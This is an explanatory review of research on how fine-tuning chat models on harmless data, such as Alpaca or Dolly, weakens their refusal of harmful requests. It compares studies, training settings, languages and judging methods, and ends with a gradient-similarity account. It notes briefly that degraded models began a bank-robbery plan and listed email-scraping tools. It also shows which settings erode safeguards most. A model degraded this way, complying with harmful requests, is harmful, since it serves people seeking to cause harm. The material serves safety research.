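# Why training on ordinary non-safety data shifts a model's behavior on harmful requests

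## Refusal, compliance and the training that changes them

A chat model is a language model trained to answer users' requests and refuse harmful ones. Businesses and researchers often fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own, to suit it to a particular trade, subject or tone. As an unintended side effect, a model that refused nearly all harmful requests before fine-tuning often refuses fewer of them afterwards, even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

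Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, refuses when a user asks how to rob a bank. After a short run of fine-tuning on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers, it responds to the same request by starting a numbered plan. After an equally short run on school mathematics problems, it still refuses. Neither dataset contains anything suggesting that robbing banks is acceptable.

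Researchers call a model aligned if it helps users and refuses harmful requests. Ordinary data, which papers often call "benign data", are training examples that contain no harmful content and aren't meant to teach safety.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it has no fixed habit of answering questions or declining them. In instruction tuning, the developer teaches the model to answer by training it on requests paired with good answers. This does not automatically teach it to refuse harmful requests. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that popular open models whose instruction data covered only general requests sometimes answered questions such as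 how to commit a crime.

Developers add safety training to get models to refuse harmful requests. The simplest kind applies ordinary instruction training to safety data, which pairs harmful requests with refusals or other safe answers. Bianchi and colleagues built such a dataset from 2,000 questions people had written to provoke bad behavior from a model. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe replies, most of which were refusals.

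Preference training works on pairs of answers instead. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, the model produces several answers to each harmful request. If one is a refusal and another is unsafe, they form a pair, with the refusal marked as chosen and the unsafe answer as rejected. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods covered in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), typically trains a second model to score answers based on human preferences. The chat model is then trained to produce answers that score highly, often with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

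Olmo 3 is an open model family with a public training recipe. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the whole sequence, which runs from pretraining and two further stages of base training to supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of that recipe, puts the supervised stage at 2.1 million examples and the preference stage at 150,000 pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in the mix, supplies 10,957 of the supervised examples. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version gave unsafe answers to SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful test requests. The rate was 39.0% for the base model. For the instruct model, it was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end of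 reinforcement learning. The entire fall had therefore happened by the end of the supervised stage, which uses the same method that customers later apply to their own data.

### The fine-tuning loss and what it leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the target answers more probable. Write $u_i$ for the user's request in training example $i$, $s_i$ for the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), $a_i$ for the target answer and $\theta$ for the weights. The loss over $m$ examples is the summed negative log-probability of the answers:

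$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, u_i)$$

Each log-probability is a sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the request and the answer so far. The request appears only as a condition, so the model learns to produce answers and receives no direct training in producing requests.

Suppose $h is a harmful request and $r$ is the aligned model's refusal. If the dataset contains no such requests, $p_\theta(r \mid h)$ does not appear in the loss, so training neither rewards the model for keeping the refusal nor penalizes it for dropping it. Researchers nevertheless observe a fairly regular drift toward compliance. An explanation has to account for both why the behavior changes and why it tends to change in that direction.

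Some drift is possible because all requests share the same weights. The gradient of an example is the direction in which that example pushes the weights. For one small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ (the size of the step), the change in the log-probability of the refusal is approximately

$$\Delta \log p_\theta(r \mid h) \approx \eta \sum_{i} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid h) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, u_i)$$

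with the sum running over the examples in that step. If the push from an ordinary example points partly against the push that would strengthen the refusal, their product is negative and the refusal becomes less likely. Nothing in the loss fixes the sign. An explanation of the effect has to say why it should so often come out negative, and why more so for some datasets than for others.

The number of weights that training can change depends on the method. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, replacing each adapted matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are long and thin. At rank 16, the setting that Cao and colleagues used, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million frozen entries and about 131,000 added trainable ones. LoRA therefore takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning,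 and much of the evidence on ordinary data comes from it.

### Kinds of data and ways of measuring

The kind of ordinary data matters. *Do as I do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes open-ended instruction data from data whose answers can be checked against known correct ones.

Instruction-style data consist of open-ended requests with free-form answers. The standard example is *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a set of 52,000 demonstrations. One request reads "Give three tips for staying healthy", and the target answer is a numbered list about diet, exercise and sleep. A request with quite different content would work as well, and so would a different good answer to this one. Dolly, a similar set of about 15,000 records by employees of the software company Databricks, includes brainstorming, summarization and open questions.

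Task-style data have checkable answers. The usual example is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. In one problem from OpenAI's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The target answer calculates her May sales, then adds them to April's to get 72.

Researchers measure how fine-tuning changes refusal by giving the model the same set of harmful requests before and after training. Harmful compliance is the share of those requests for which the model provides the help requested. Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when no one is attacking the model. The figure depends on the requests and on the judge, which is now usually another language model. Cao and colleagues have their judge sort answers into refusals, deflections (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text, and they count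 only compliance.

A model that refused everything would have a harmful-compliance rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model is good. The opposite error is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, usually because they look harmful. Bianchi and colleagues give the example "How can I kill weeds?" and found that such refusals increased when they trained models on too much safety data.

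Other measurements use the model's internal representations, which are vectors it computes as it reads to encode the text so far. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a representation, such as whether the request is harmful. The token at which the representation is taken also matters. A chat template uses fixed tokens to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's answer, and the model computes the first token of its reply at the last of these tokens.

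### The first report

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew wide attention to the effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Much of their paper concerns deliberate misuse, but they also examined what happens when a customer with no bad intent fine-tunes an aligned model on ordinary data. For example, a company might turn the model into a tutor for high school students and trust the original safety training to hold.

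They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and on Dolly. To keep the models from learning safety behavior from this data, they first removed examples containing sensitive phrases, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly. The results therefore apply to versions of the datasets with most of their incidental refusals removed. For Llama, they followed Meta's official recipe, with full fine-tuning, a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and 128 examples per step. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where they could set only the number of epochs (passes through the data).

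The test set held 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers with a score of 5. This is a strict form of harmful compliance, since an answer with a score of 4 does not count. Qi and colleagues kept the system prompt the same before and after, so a change of prompt cannot account for the difference. One epoch gave these results:

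| Model | Dataset | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Both models still gave fully harmful answers to only a minority of the requests. But the rise appeared in every combination of model and dataset, and under settings the vendors recommended. Its size depended on how it was measured. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, and with a keyword search instead of GPT-4 as the judge, the rate rose from 0% to only 5.2% for the Alpaca-trained Llama and from 0.8% to 20.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

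Training settings made a large difference. When Llama was trained on Alpaca, raising the learning rate to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ increased the harmfulness rate from 16.1% to 34.2% with the batch size (the number of examples per step) held at 128. Cutting the batch size to 16 at that higher learning rate increased it further, to 46.4%. Qi and colleagues suggested that larger and less stable updates move the model further from its original alignment. The experiment does not separate this explanation from the possible effect of more training steps, since one pass through some 50,000 examples takes about 390 steps at a batch size of 128 and about 3,100 at 16.

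The rate of harmful answers was lower after five epochs of training than after one. It fell from 31.8% to 23.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 16.1% to 13.0% for Llama. The paper's explanation is that overfitting probably made the models worse at many tasks, including giving harmful answers.

LoRA offered no protection either. After training on Alpaca, Llama was at 25.2% with LoRA and 16.1% with full fine-tuning. These figures are not directly comparable, because the LoRA run used a higher learning rate and a batch size of 16. Full fine-tuning at that batch size reached a similar 23.6%.

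Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. One was catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning when they train on something new. The other was a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Safety training balances the two, and data that reward only helpfulness may upset that balance. They tested neither explanation, and their main results fit both. The epoch figures don't fit well with the simplest version of forgetting, in which every further pass weakens refusal a little more, but the overfitting they mentioned could also explain those figures. In both models, refusal weakened more in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others. They suggested that uneven coverage in the original safety data or in the pretraining text might be the reason.

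GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are long out of date, and later studies cover many more models and datasets. Researchers have also proposed more causes. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists safety training that affects only the first few tokens of an answer, refusal that depends on a sparse set of weights, a rapid return toward pretrained behavior, and similarity between datasets. Most of the proposed causes fit one of four explanations.

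- On the similarity view, some harmless examples resemble harmful ones inside the model, in their representations or their gradients, so that training on them moves the weights much as harmful examples would.
- On the instruction-following view, example after example of a request promptly carried out strengthens a general readiness to do what the user asks, at the expense of refusal.
- On the style view, the model picks up a manner of answering, such as going straight into a list, and a reply that opens in that manner seldom turns into a refusal.
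- On the fragility view, refusal has so slight a hold on the model that almost any further training weakens it, whatever the data contain.

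## How much ordinary training changes refusal rates, and with which data

The four explanations differ on which datasets should weaken refusal. If the fragility explanation is right, training on school mathematics should weaken refusal about as much as equally intensive training on Alpaca. If the style explanation is right, mathematics could well have less effect, because a worked sum reads nothing like an answer to an open-ended request. Qi and colleagues' first report could not settle this, because Alpaca and Dolly are both instruction-style datasets. Settling it requires a comparison that changes only the training data and keeps the models, settings and test requests the same.

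### Eight models and five datasets

Cao and colleagues made such a comparison with eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Three of their datasets were instruction-style (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions) and two were task-style (GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions). They trained every model on each dataset using LoRA, always with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and 200 steps of 8 examples. Repeating each run with three random seeds (numbers that fix the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples) gave 120 fine-tuned models. They also fully fine-tuned two of the models on the instruction-style datasets, which added 18 more.

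Each model then responded to 288 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, in at most 128 tokens. The table gives harmful compliance in percent for the LoRA runs. Where results differed across the three seeds, it shows the lowest and highest figures.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.4–59.0 | 34.0–57.6 | 35.8–42.7 | 0.3 | 1.0–1.4 |
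| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 24.7–26.4 | 24.7–32.3 | 23.3–33.7 | 2.8–3.5 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 63.5–67.7 | 46.2–51.7 | 77.4–91.7 | 21.9–25.0 | 22.6–28.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 18.1–23.6 | 9.7–18.1 | 13.9–15.3 | 4.5–5.9 | 1.7–4.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 19.4–29.2 | 29.2–47.6 | 6.9–11.8 | 24.3–35.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 16.3–24.0 | 11.1–19.1 | 10.1–35.8 | 0.7–1.7 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 16.3–21.9 | 13.9–16.7 | 0.3–1.0 | 0.3–0.7 |
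| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 16.7–21.9 | 11.1–17.4 | 18.1–20.5 | 1.0–2.1 | 0.3–2.8 |

The last model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. In the other seven, the median rise in harmful compliance was 22 points for Alpaca, 22 for Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. Cao and colleagues count a run as weakening refusal if it raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points. By that standard, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its runs on these seven models, Dolly in 18 of 21 and Code-Alpaca in 15 of 21. The remaining nine runs raised compliance by 2 to 10 points.

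Training on the task-style datasets mostly had little effect on refusal. Llama complied with two of the 288 requests before training and with one after training on GSM8K. Compliance fell slightly in all six task-style runs of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B. This doesn't necessarily mean the models refused more often, because deflections and incoherent answers also count as non-compliance.

Subject matter does not explain the split. Programming is as unrelated to crime as school mathematics is, yet after training on Code-Alpaca, Ministral-8B reached 91.7% in one run, the highest figure in the study. Code-Alpaca has the same form as Alpaca and Dolly, a request to do something followed by a free-form answer.

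OLMo-2-13B is an exception to this pattern. Training on GSM8K raised its harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points, about as much as Alpaca did and far more than Code-Alpaca. Training on MedQA under identical settings left its harmful compliance at 0.3%. The experiment does not show why, but the exception is too large and too consistent across seeds to attribute to chance, so data with checkable answers are not always safe.

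The same data also shifted some models much more than others. Training on Alpaca added 34 to 58 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 11 to 20 in Qwen3-32B. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models shifted less after Alpaca, but they also differed in how they were originally trained. Their developers trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions on the outputs of larger models (distillation) and used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter version.

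Most of the change came early in training. Cao and colleagues tested one seed of each LoRA run at several points during training. Among the runs that ended with weakened refusal, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 steps (200 examples), 18 points after 50 steps, and 22 points by the end. The median rise for the other runs stayed at zero throughout.

Even a badly affected model still refused some harmful requests. After the same Alpaca run that made it answer the bank-robbery request, Llama also listed tools for scraping email addresses, but it refused, in a stock sentence, to explain how to steal personal information for fraud. Asked how to grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, it replied that this was not recommended.

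### LoRA, full fine-tuning and the strength of training

Full fine-tuning raised harmful compliance more than LoRA did in the same study. After training on the three instruction-style datasets, Llama's harmful compliance ranged from 53.5% to 84.4% with full fine-tuning and from 34.0% to 59.0% with LoRA. Qwen3-8B's ranged from 40.6% to 70.8% with full fine-tuning and from 23.3% to 33.7% with LoRA. Cao and colleagues did not try full fine-tuning on GSM8K or MedQA, so their results do not show whether task-style data stay harmless under that method.

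In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much wider gap between the two methods on very small datasets. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They measured harmful compliance with HEx-PHI, the benchmark from Qi and colleagues' paper, using GPT-4o mini as the judge, and general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. All figures are percentages averaged over two seeds.

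| Model | Training | Harmful compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| | full, 100 examples | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| | full, 5,000 examples | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| | LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| | LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| | full, 100 examples | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| | full, 5,000 examples | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| | LoRA, 100 examples | 4.5 | 74.2 |
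| | LoRA, 5,000 examples | 9.1 | 71.7 |

The figure of 75.4% after 100 harmless examples comes from harsh training. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-5}$, two and a half times the one in Meta's official recipe for Llama 2, and Qi and colleagues had already found that raising the rate to this level doubled the harmfulness of their Alpaca-trained Llama. Llama also lost nearly 14 points on MMLU in the same run, which a company that checked its tutoring or support model would probably have noticed. An answer doesn't have to be competent to count as unsafe. After 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, but the judge still marked 71.2% of its answers to harmful requests as unsafe.

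Harmful compliance also rose sharply in models that lost little general ability, so general damage doesn't fully explain the rise. After training on 100 examples, Qwen2.5 lost fewer than 5 points on MMLU, while its harmful compliance rose by 56 points. With LoRA and 5,000 examples, Llama lost about 3 points of general knowledge and gained almost 39 points of harmful compliance. These two runs look more like customizations that someone might deploy.

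LoRA's apparent protection at 100 examples may partly reflect how short the training was. With a batch size of 32, five passes through 100 examples come to about 20 updates, a tenth of the number that Cao and colleagues used. When Guo and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples, Llama reached 44.8%, well within the 34% to 59% that Cao and colleagues found for the same model, dataset and method. The two papers' results are therefore closer than their headline figures. But too few updates cannot be the only reason for the low LoRA figure, since full fine-tuning on 100 examples took only about 25 updates and disturbed refusal far more than LoRA did at these settings.

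A low initial rate of harmful compliance did not reliably predict a low rate after ordinary training. Guo and colleagues first gave some copies of each model extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, which reduced harmful compliance on HEx-PHI to 0%. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 85.7% in the Llama copy trained on 256 safety examples and to 59.6% in the copy trained on about 10,000. The 256-example copy ended with a higher rate than the ordinary instruct model, which had started at 6.2%. A Llama model that they aligned by preference training instead rose from 0% to 67.0%. Dolly had a similar effect to Alpaca, with 100 examples bringing the original Llama and Qwen models to 66.9% and 73.6%.

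### Task-style data under other settings

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only on instruction-style data, while Eiras and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven task-style datasets. These covered GSM8K, true-or-false questions, multiple-choice exams and several kinds of sentence completion, and ranged from about 5,000 to almost 100,000 examples. Each run was one epoch of LoRA on a full dataset in its usual format.

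The model complied with none of the instructions in a set of harmful instructions, either before training or after training on any of the datasets. On a second set, made up of harmful questions, its compliance rate fell from 19% to between 14% and 18%. After training on PIQA, a dataset about everyday physical tasks, Llama 3 8B stayed at 0% on the first set and GPT-3.5 went from 0% to 0.19%. The training did have an effect, since Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 19% to 30%. More epochs on PIQA raised accuracy further without raising harmful compliance much.

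These runs were gentle, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, a tenth of what Cao and colleagues used with LoRA. Eiras and colleagues also did not train on Alpaca or Dolly in the same way. They compared their rates of zero with the rates that Qi and colleagues had reported for those datasets, which came from full fine-tuning, other test requests and another judge. The comparison alone therefore cannot show that the kind of data made the difference. The grid of Cao and colleagues is stronger evidence because it tested both kinds of data under the same, more forceful settings, and training on GSM8K still had no effect in seven of the eight models.

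*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) contradicts this. It proposes a training method that protects refusal and compares it with standard LoRA, partly on ordinary data. It reports that after LoRA training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 34% to 39% of harmful requests on three test sets, and the smaller Gemma-2-2B with 39% to 46%. Training Llama on MedQA gave 33% to 38%, and OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, gave 34.5% to 39.5%. In these results, the kind of data made almost no difference.

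This result differs sharply from that of Cao and colleagues. Both papers trained the same Llama model on GSM8K with LoRA and tested it on requests from AdvBench, but one reported 36% and the other, which also included HarmBench requests, reported 0.3%. The shared model, dataset and broad method can't explain the gap, but three other differences might.

- The training may have been stronger. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri give no learning rate, number of epochs or amount of data for these runs. The model still solved 81% of GSM8K problems afterwards, so it had not collapsed, but they did not report a test of general knowledge that would reveal milder damage.
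- The format may have differed. Cao and colleagues put all training examples into each model's own chat template. A model that trains or answers in another format may refuse less often for that reason alone.
- The counting certainly differed. In every row of Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's results, the rates of refusal and successful attack add up to 100%. That leaves no category for evasive or garbled replies, which Cao and colleagues label separately.

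The harmfulness scores are also doubtful because they seem inconsistent with the attack success and refusal rates. After GSM8K training, 36% of Llama's answers to AdvBench requests counted as successful attacks, yet 42% received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. With the protective method, the model refused 96.5% of the same requests, yet 24% of its answers still received such a rating. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri do not name the judge used for these figures.

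The more fully documented evidence suggests that training on GSM8K and similar datasets usually leaves refusal intact. But the OLMo-2-13B result suggests the higher figures could be real, and researchers could find out which setting produces them if the training recipe were published.

### Training and testing in other languages

All the experiments so far used English. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of the same ordinary data in different languages. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 requests and answers modeled on Dolly, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated the set into eight more languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Irish and Tagalog. They used LoRA to train six small models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They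 evaluated 357 models in total, including repeats with different seeds, longer runs and variations in settings.

They tested each model with the 440 requests of SORRY-Bench, once in English and once in the language of its training data. The results varied in size and even in direction:

- Gemma-3-1B complied with far more harmful requests after training in any language except Irish, and its rate often doubled.
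- Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant in English whatever language it had trained in. When tested in the training language, it did so for only about half of the languages.
- Qwen3-0.6B became less compliant after training in every language except Chinese. It also complied with fewer harmless requests, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the smallest model in the study had simply deteriorated.

English-only tests can miss large shifts, as the results for Gemma-3-4B show most clearly. Training in English barely changed the model's behavior in English, and training in other languages generally lowered its compliance with harmful requests in English. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Across the study, the shift measured in the training language was larger than the shift measured by the standard English-only test in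 about two-thirds of cases. This is partly because most models started with a lower compliance rate outside English, so the same rise in percentage points produced a larger ratio.

Hawkins and colleagues used a version of LoRA in which the added matrices had an unusually large effect on the model. A milder version also produced shifts. Changes in general ability, measured on a short form of MMLU, showed no consistent relation to changes in refusal. Both rose in Gemma-3-1B, but they moved in opposite directions in Llama-3.2-1B.

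Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model's answers less safe in languages that the data doesn't include. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model of 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They scored its answers to 291 harmful requests with a safety classifier, which labels text as safe or unsafe. The share of Korean answers labeled unsafe rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. The share rose by 4.4 percentage points in Chinese, and they detected no rise in English. When they replaced the Korean examples with more English and Chinese ones, the Korean rate still reached about 18%. The rate also rose by 11.7 points in Thai and 8.1 in Vietnamese, neither of which was in the training data.

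The same team tried narrower data, 1,200 news articles with one-sentence summaries. Flagged answers in Korean rose by 4.5 points, about a third of the rise after open-ended instructions. A summary has a reference answer but no single correct wording, so this dataset falls between instruction-style and task-style data, and its effect was also in between. The two runs also differed in the number of examples, so the comparison is rough.

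Training on the open-ended instructions lowered the quality of the model's answers to ordinary requests from 6.32 to 5.89 on a scale of 1 to 7. To test whether any change to the weights as large as the one from fine-tuning would weaken safety, Nikkumbh and colleagues added random changes of the same size. They detected no rise in flagged Korean answers in either of two attempts, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size.

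### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes it harder to compare their behavior before and after training. Cao and colleagues repeated their LoRA runs on one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They let it write up to 1,024 tokens, and when it finished its reasoning, they judged only the final answer.

Before any fine-tuning, the model's final answers already complied with 44% of the harmful requests. After training on the instruction-style datasets, whose answers contain no reasoning, the model almost stopped reasoning. In eight of the nine runs, at most 17 of 676 answers contained a complete chain of reasoning. The judge was therefore scoring answers that followed reasoning before training and immediate replies after it. Cao and colleagues left the model out of their main results because a change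 in compliance could come from the loss of reasoning as much as from a weaker tendency to refuse.

The experiment trained a reasoning model on ordinary direct answers, so it does not show what happens when a direct-answer model is trained on chains of reasoning.

Reinforcement learning might also affect refusal differently from supervised fine-tuning, because the model trains on its own answers. The fine-tuning runs described above were all supervised, except in one part of Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's paper, which trained edits to the model's internal representations toward the same kind of target answers. Latif and colleagues' measurements of Olmo 3 hint that reinforcement learning may change refusal little, since the rate of unsafe answers rose by only about a point between supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning. But those later stages were part of the developers' own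 recipe for an aligned model. A fair test would train two copies of one finished model on the same ordinary problems, one with each method.

### How far the rates can be trusted

A harmful-compliance rate depends on who or what judges the answers. Early studies often searched for stock phrases such as "I can't" and counted every answer without one as a success for the attacker. The Llama reply about antibiotic-resistant bacteria opened by saying that the procedure was not recommended. It used no stock phrase there, so a keyword search could easily count it as compliance, but the judge model of Cao and colleagues labeled it a refusal. Fine-tuning can change how a model words its refusals, so a keyword search may report a loss of refusal when only the wording has changed. It can also count an answer as a refusal when the model apologizes and then helps.

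Model judges read the whole answer, or as much of it as the experimenters supply. Cao and colleagues had two models from different developers label every answer. The judges agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases for the seven main models and their LoRA versions. Agreement fell to 93.3% for full fine-tuning, where the answers were less fluent. For one Dolly-trained Llama, one judge's labels gave a compliance rate of 53.5% and the other's gave 59.4%. Both figures support the conclusion that refusal had collapsed. However, two judges can agree and both be wrong, and no person labeled these answers. Eiras and colleagues did compare their judge with a human reader on 120 answers and found 92.5% agreement.

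Definitions also differ between judges. Cao and colleagues told their judge to count partial help, even with a disclaimer attached. Qi and colleagues counted only top scores, which would produce a lower rate for the same answers. This is one reason not to compare percentages directly across papers.

The choice of test requests can matter as much as the training. Before any fine-tuning, both of Guo and colleagues' instruct models withstood about 93% or more of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, but one of them withstood only 44.8% of those in StrongREJECT, another public set. Extra safety training on about 10,000 examples raised that model's StrongREJECT rate to 90.5%. Training on 100 ordinary examples then lowered it to 47.0%, close to the rate for the model as its developer released it.

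Chance differences between repeat runs are another source of error. In the grid of Cao and colleagues, the three seeds for one model and dataset differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, for Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca, where the rates were 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8%. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, at least one seed crossed the 10-point line for weakened refusal while another did not, so a single run could have led to either conclusion. The contrast between Alpaca and GSM8K is still clear in most models, but a ranking of Alpaca against Dolly is unreliable, and a shift of a few points in a single run is very weak evidence of a real change.

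The judge may also react to the way a fine-tuned model writes. This would be a more serious problem than chance errors, because it would push every result in the same direction instead of averaging out over many runs. To test for it, Nikkumbh and colleagues asked three native speakers from outside the team to read the Korean answers without knowing which came from the fine-tuned model. All three found more unsafe answers after fine-tuning, so the increase was real, but the classifier overstated it. On comparable scales, the readers put the rise at 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points, while the classifier put it at 14.1.

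A second check supported the same conclusion. Nikkumbh and colleagues gave the models harmless requests that merely look dangerous. A classifier that responds only to harm should flag about as many of these answers after fine-tuning as before, but the share of Korean answers flagged rose by 5.5 percentage points. If that entire increase came from the way the models answered rather than from harmful content, subtracting it would reduce the rise on harmful requests from 12.7 points to 7.2.

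Human readers were not fully reliable either. One author also read Korean answers from Tiny Aya without knowing their origin and found no statistically clear rise in unsafe answers. For Granite 4.1, a model from another family, two of the four readers detected a rise and two did not. The two later outside readers agreed fairly well with each other and with the first outside reader, but poorly with the author. Whether an answer is unsafe is partly a matter of judgment, so one careful reader may not be enough to calibrate a classifier.

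The study also shows that refusals can fall without a similar rise in harmful answers. Tiny Aya's refusals of harmful requests in Swahili fell by 9.3 points, while the share of answers flagged as harmful rose by only 0.3 points. In English, refusals fell by 5.3 points with no detected rise in flagged answers. The model gave more replies that were neither refusals nor flagged as harmful by the classifier. Measuring only refusals would have suggested clear damage in both languages. The Swahili figures are less certain because the classifier agreed less with human labels in that language, and those labels relied on English translations. Hawkins and colleagues also translated answers into English before judging them, so their results outside English may contain similar errors.

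An overstatement of this size would not overturn the main result from English-language instruction data. Even if human readers confirmed less than half of the rise in Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance after training on Alpaca, the rate would still have gone from under 1% to at least 14%. There is also no direct evidence of such a bias in English. On 40 English prompts from Tiny Aya, neither the classifier nor the two human readers detected a change. Small shifts and comparisons between languages are much less certain.

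## The view that harmless examples resemble harmful ones inside the model

Fine-tuning on Alpaca usually weakens refusal, while fine-tuning on GSM8K usually doesn't. The similarity view attributes this difference to how closely the harmless examples resemble harmful ones inside the model. Instructions for brewing tea and for stealing an identity cover quite different topics, but training on either may push many of the same weights in the same direction. If that happens often enough, fine-tuning on harmless data is a weaker form of harmful training.

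### Why similar gradients move a model alike

The earlier formula for the drift in refusals is one case of a general result about any two examples. Take an ordinary training example $z$ and another example $z'$ that the model does not train on. Write $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss on $z$ with weights $\theta$, and $g(z)$ for the gradient of that loss. Moving the weights along $g(z)$ raises the loss fastest, so a training step with learning rate $\eta$ goes the opposite way:

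$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g(z)$$

If the step is small, the loss on $z'$ changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient with the change in the weights:

$$\ell(z';\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx \ell(z';\theta) + g(z')\cdot(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta) = \ell(z';\theta) - \eta\, g(z)\cdot g(z')$$

One step on $z$ therefore lowers the loss on $z'$ by about $\eta\, g(z)\cdot g(z')$. If $z'$ is a harmful request paired with a harmful answer and the two gradients have a positive dot product, training on $z$ makes the harmful answer more probable, even if $z$ looks harmless.

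He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this result as a diagnostic tool, to find out which examples in an ordinary dataset do the damage. A rise in the probability of a harmful answer is not enough by itself, because the model goes on refusing as long as the refusal stays more probable. What matters is the balance between the two. Let $c$ be the harmful answer to a harmful request $h$ and $r$ the refusal, with gradients $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$. Applying the approximation to each answer and subtracting gives

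$$\Delta\left[\log p_\theta(c\mid h)-\log p_\theta(r\mid h)\right] \approx \eta\,\bigl(g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}\bigr)$$

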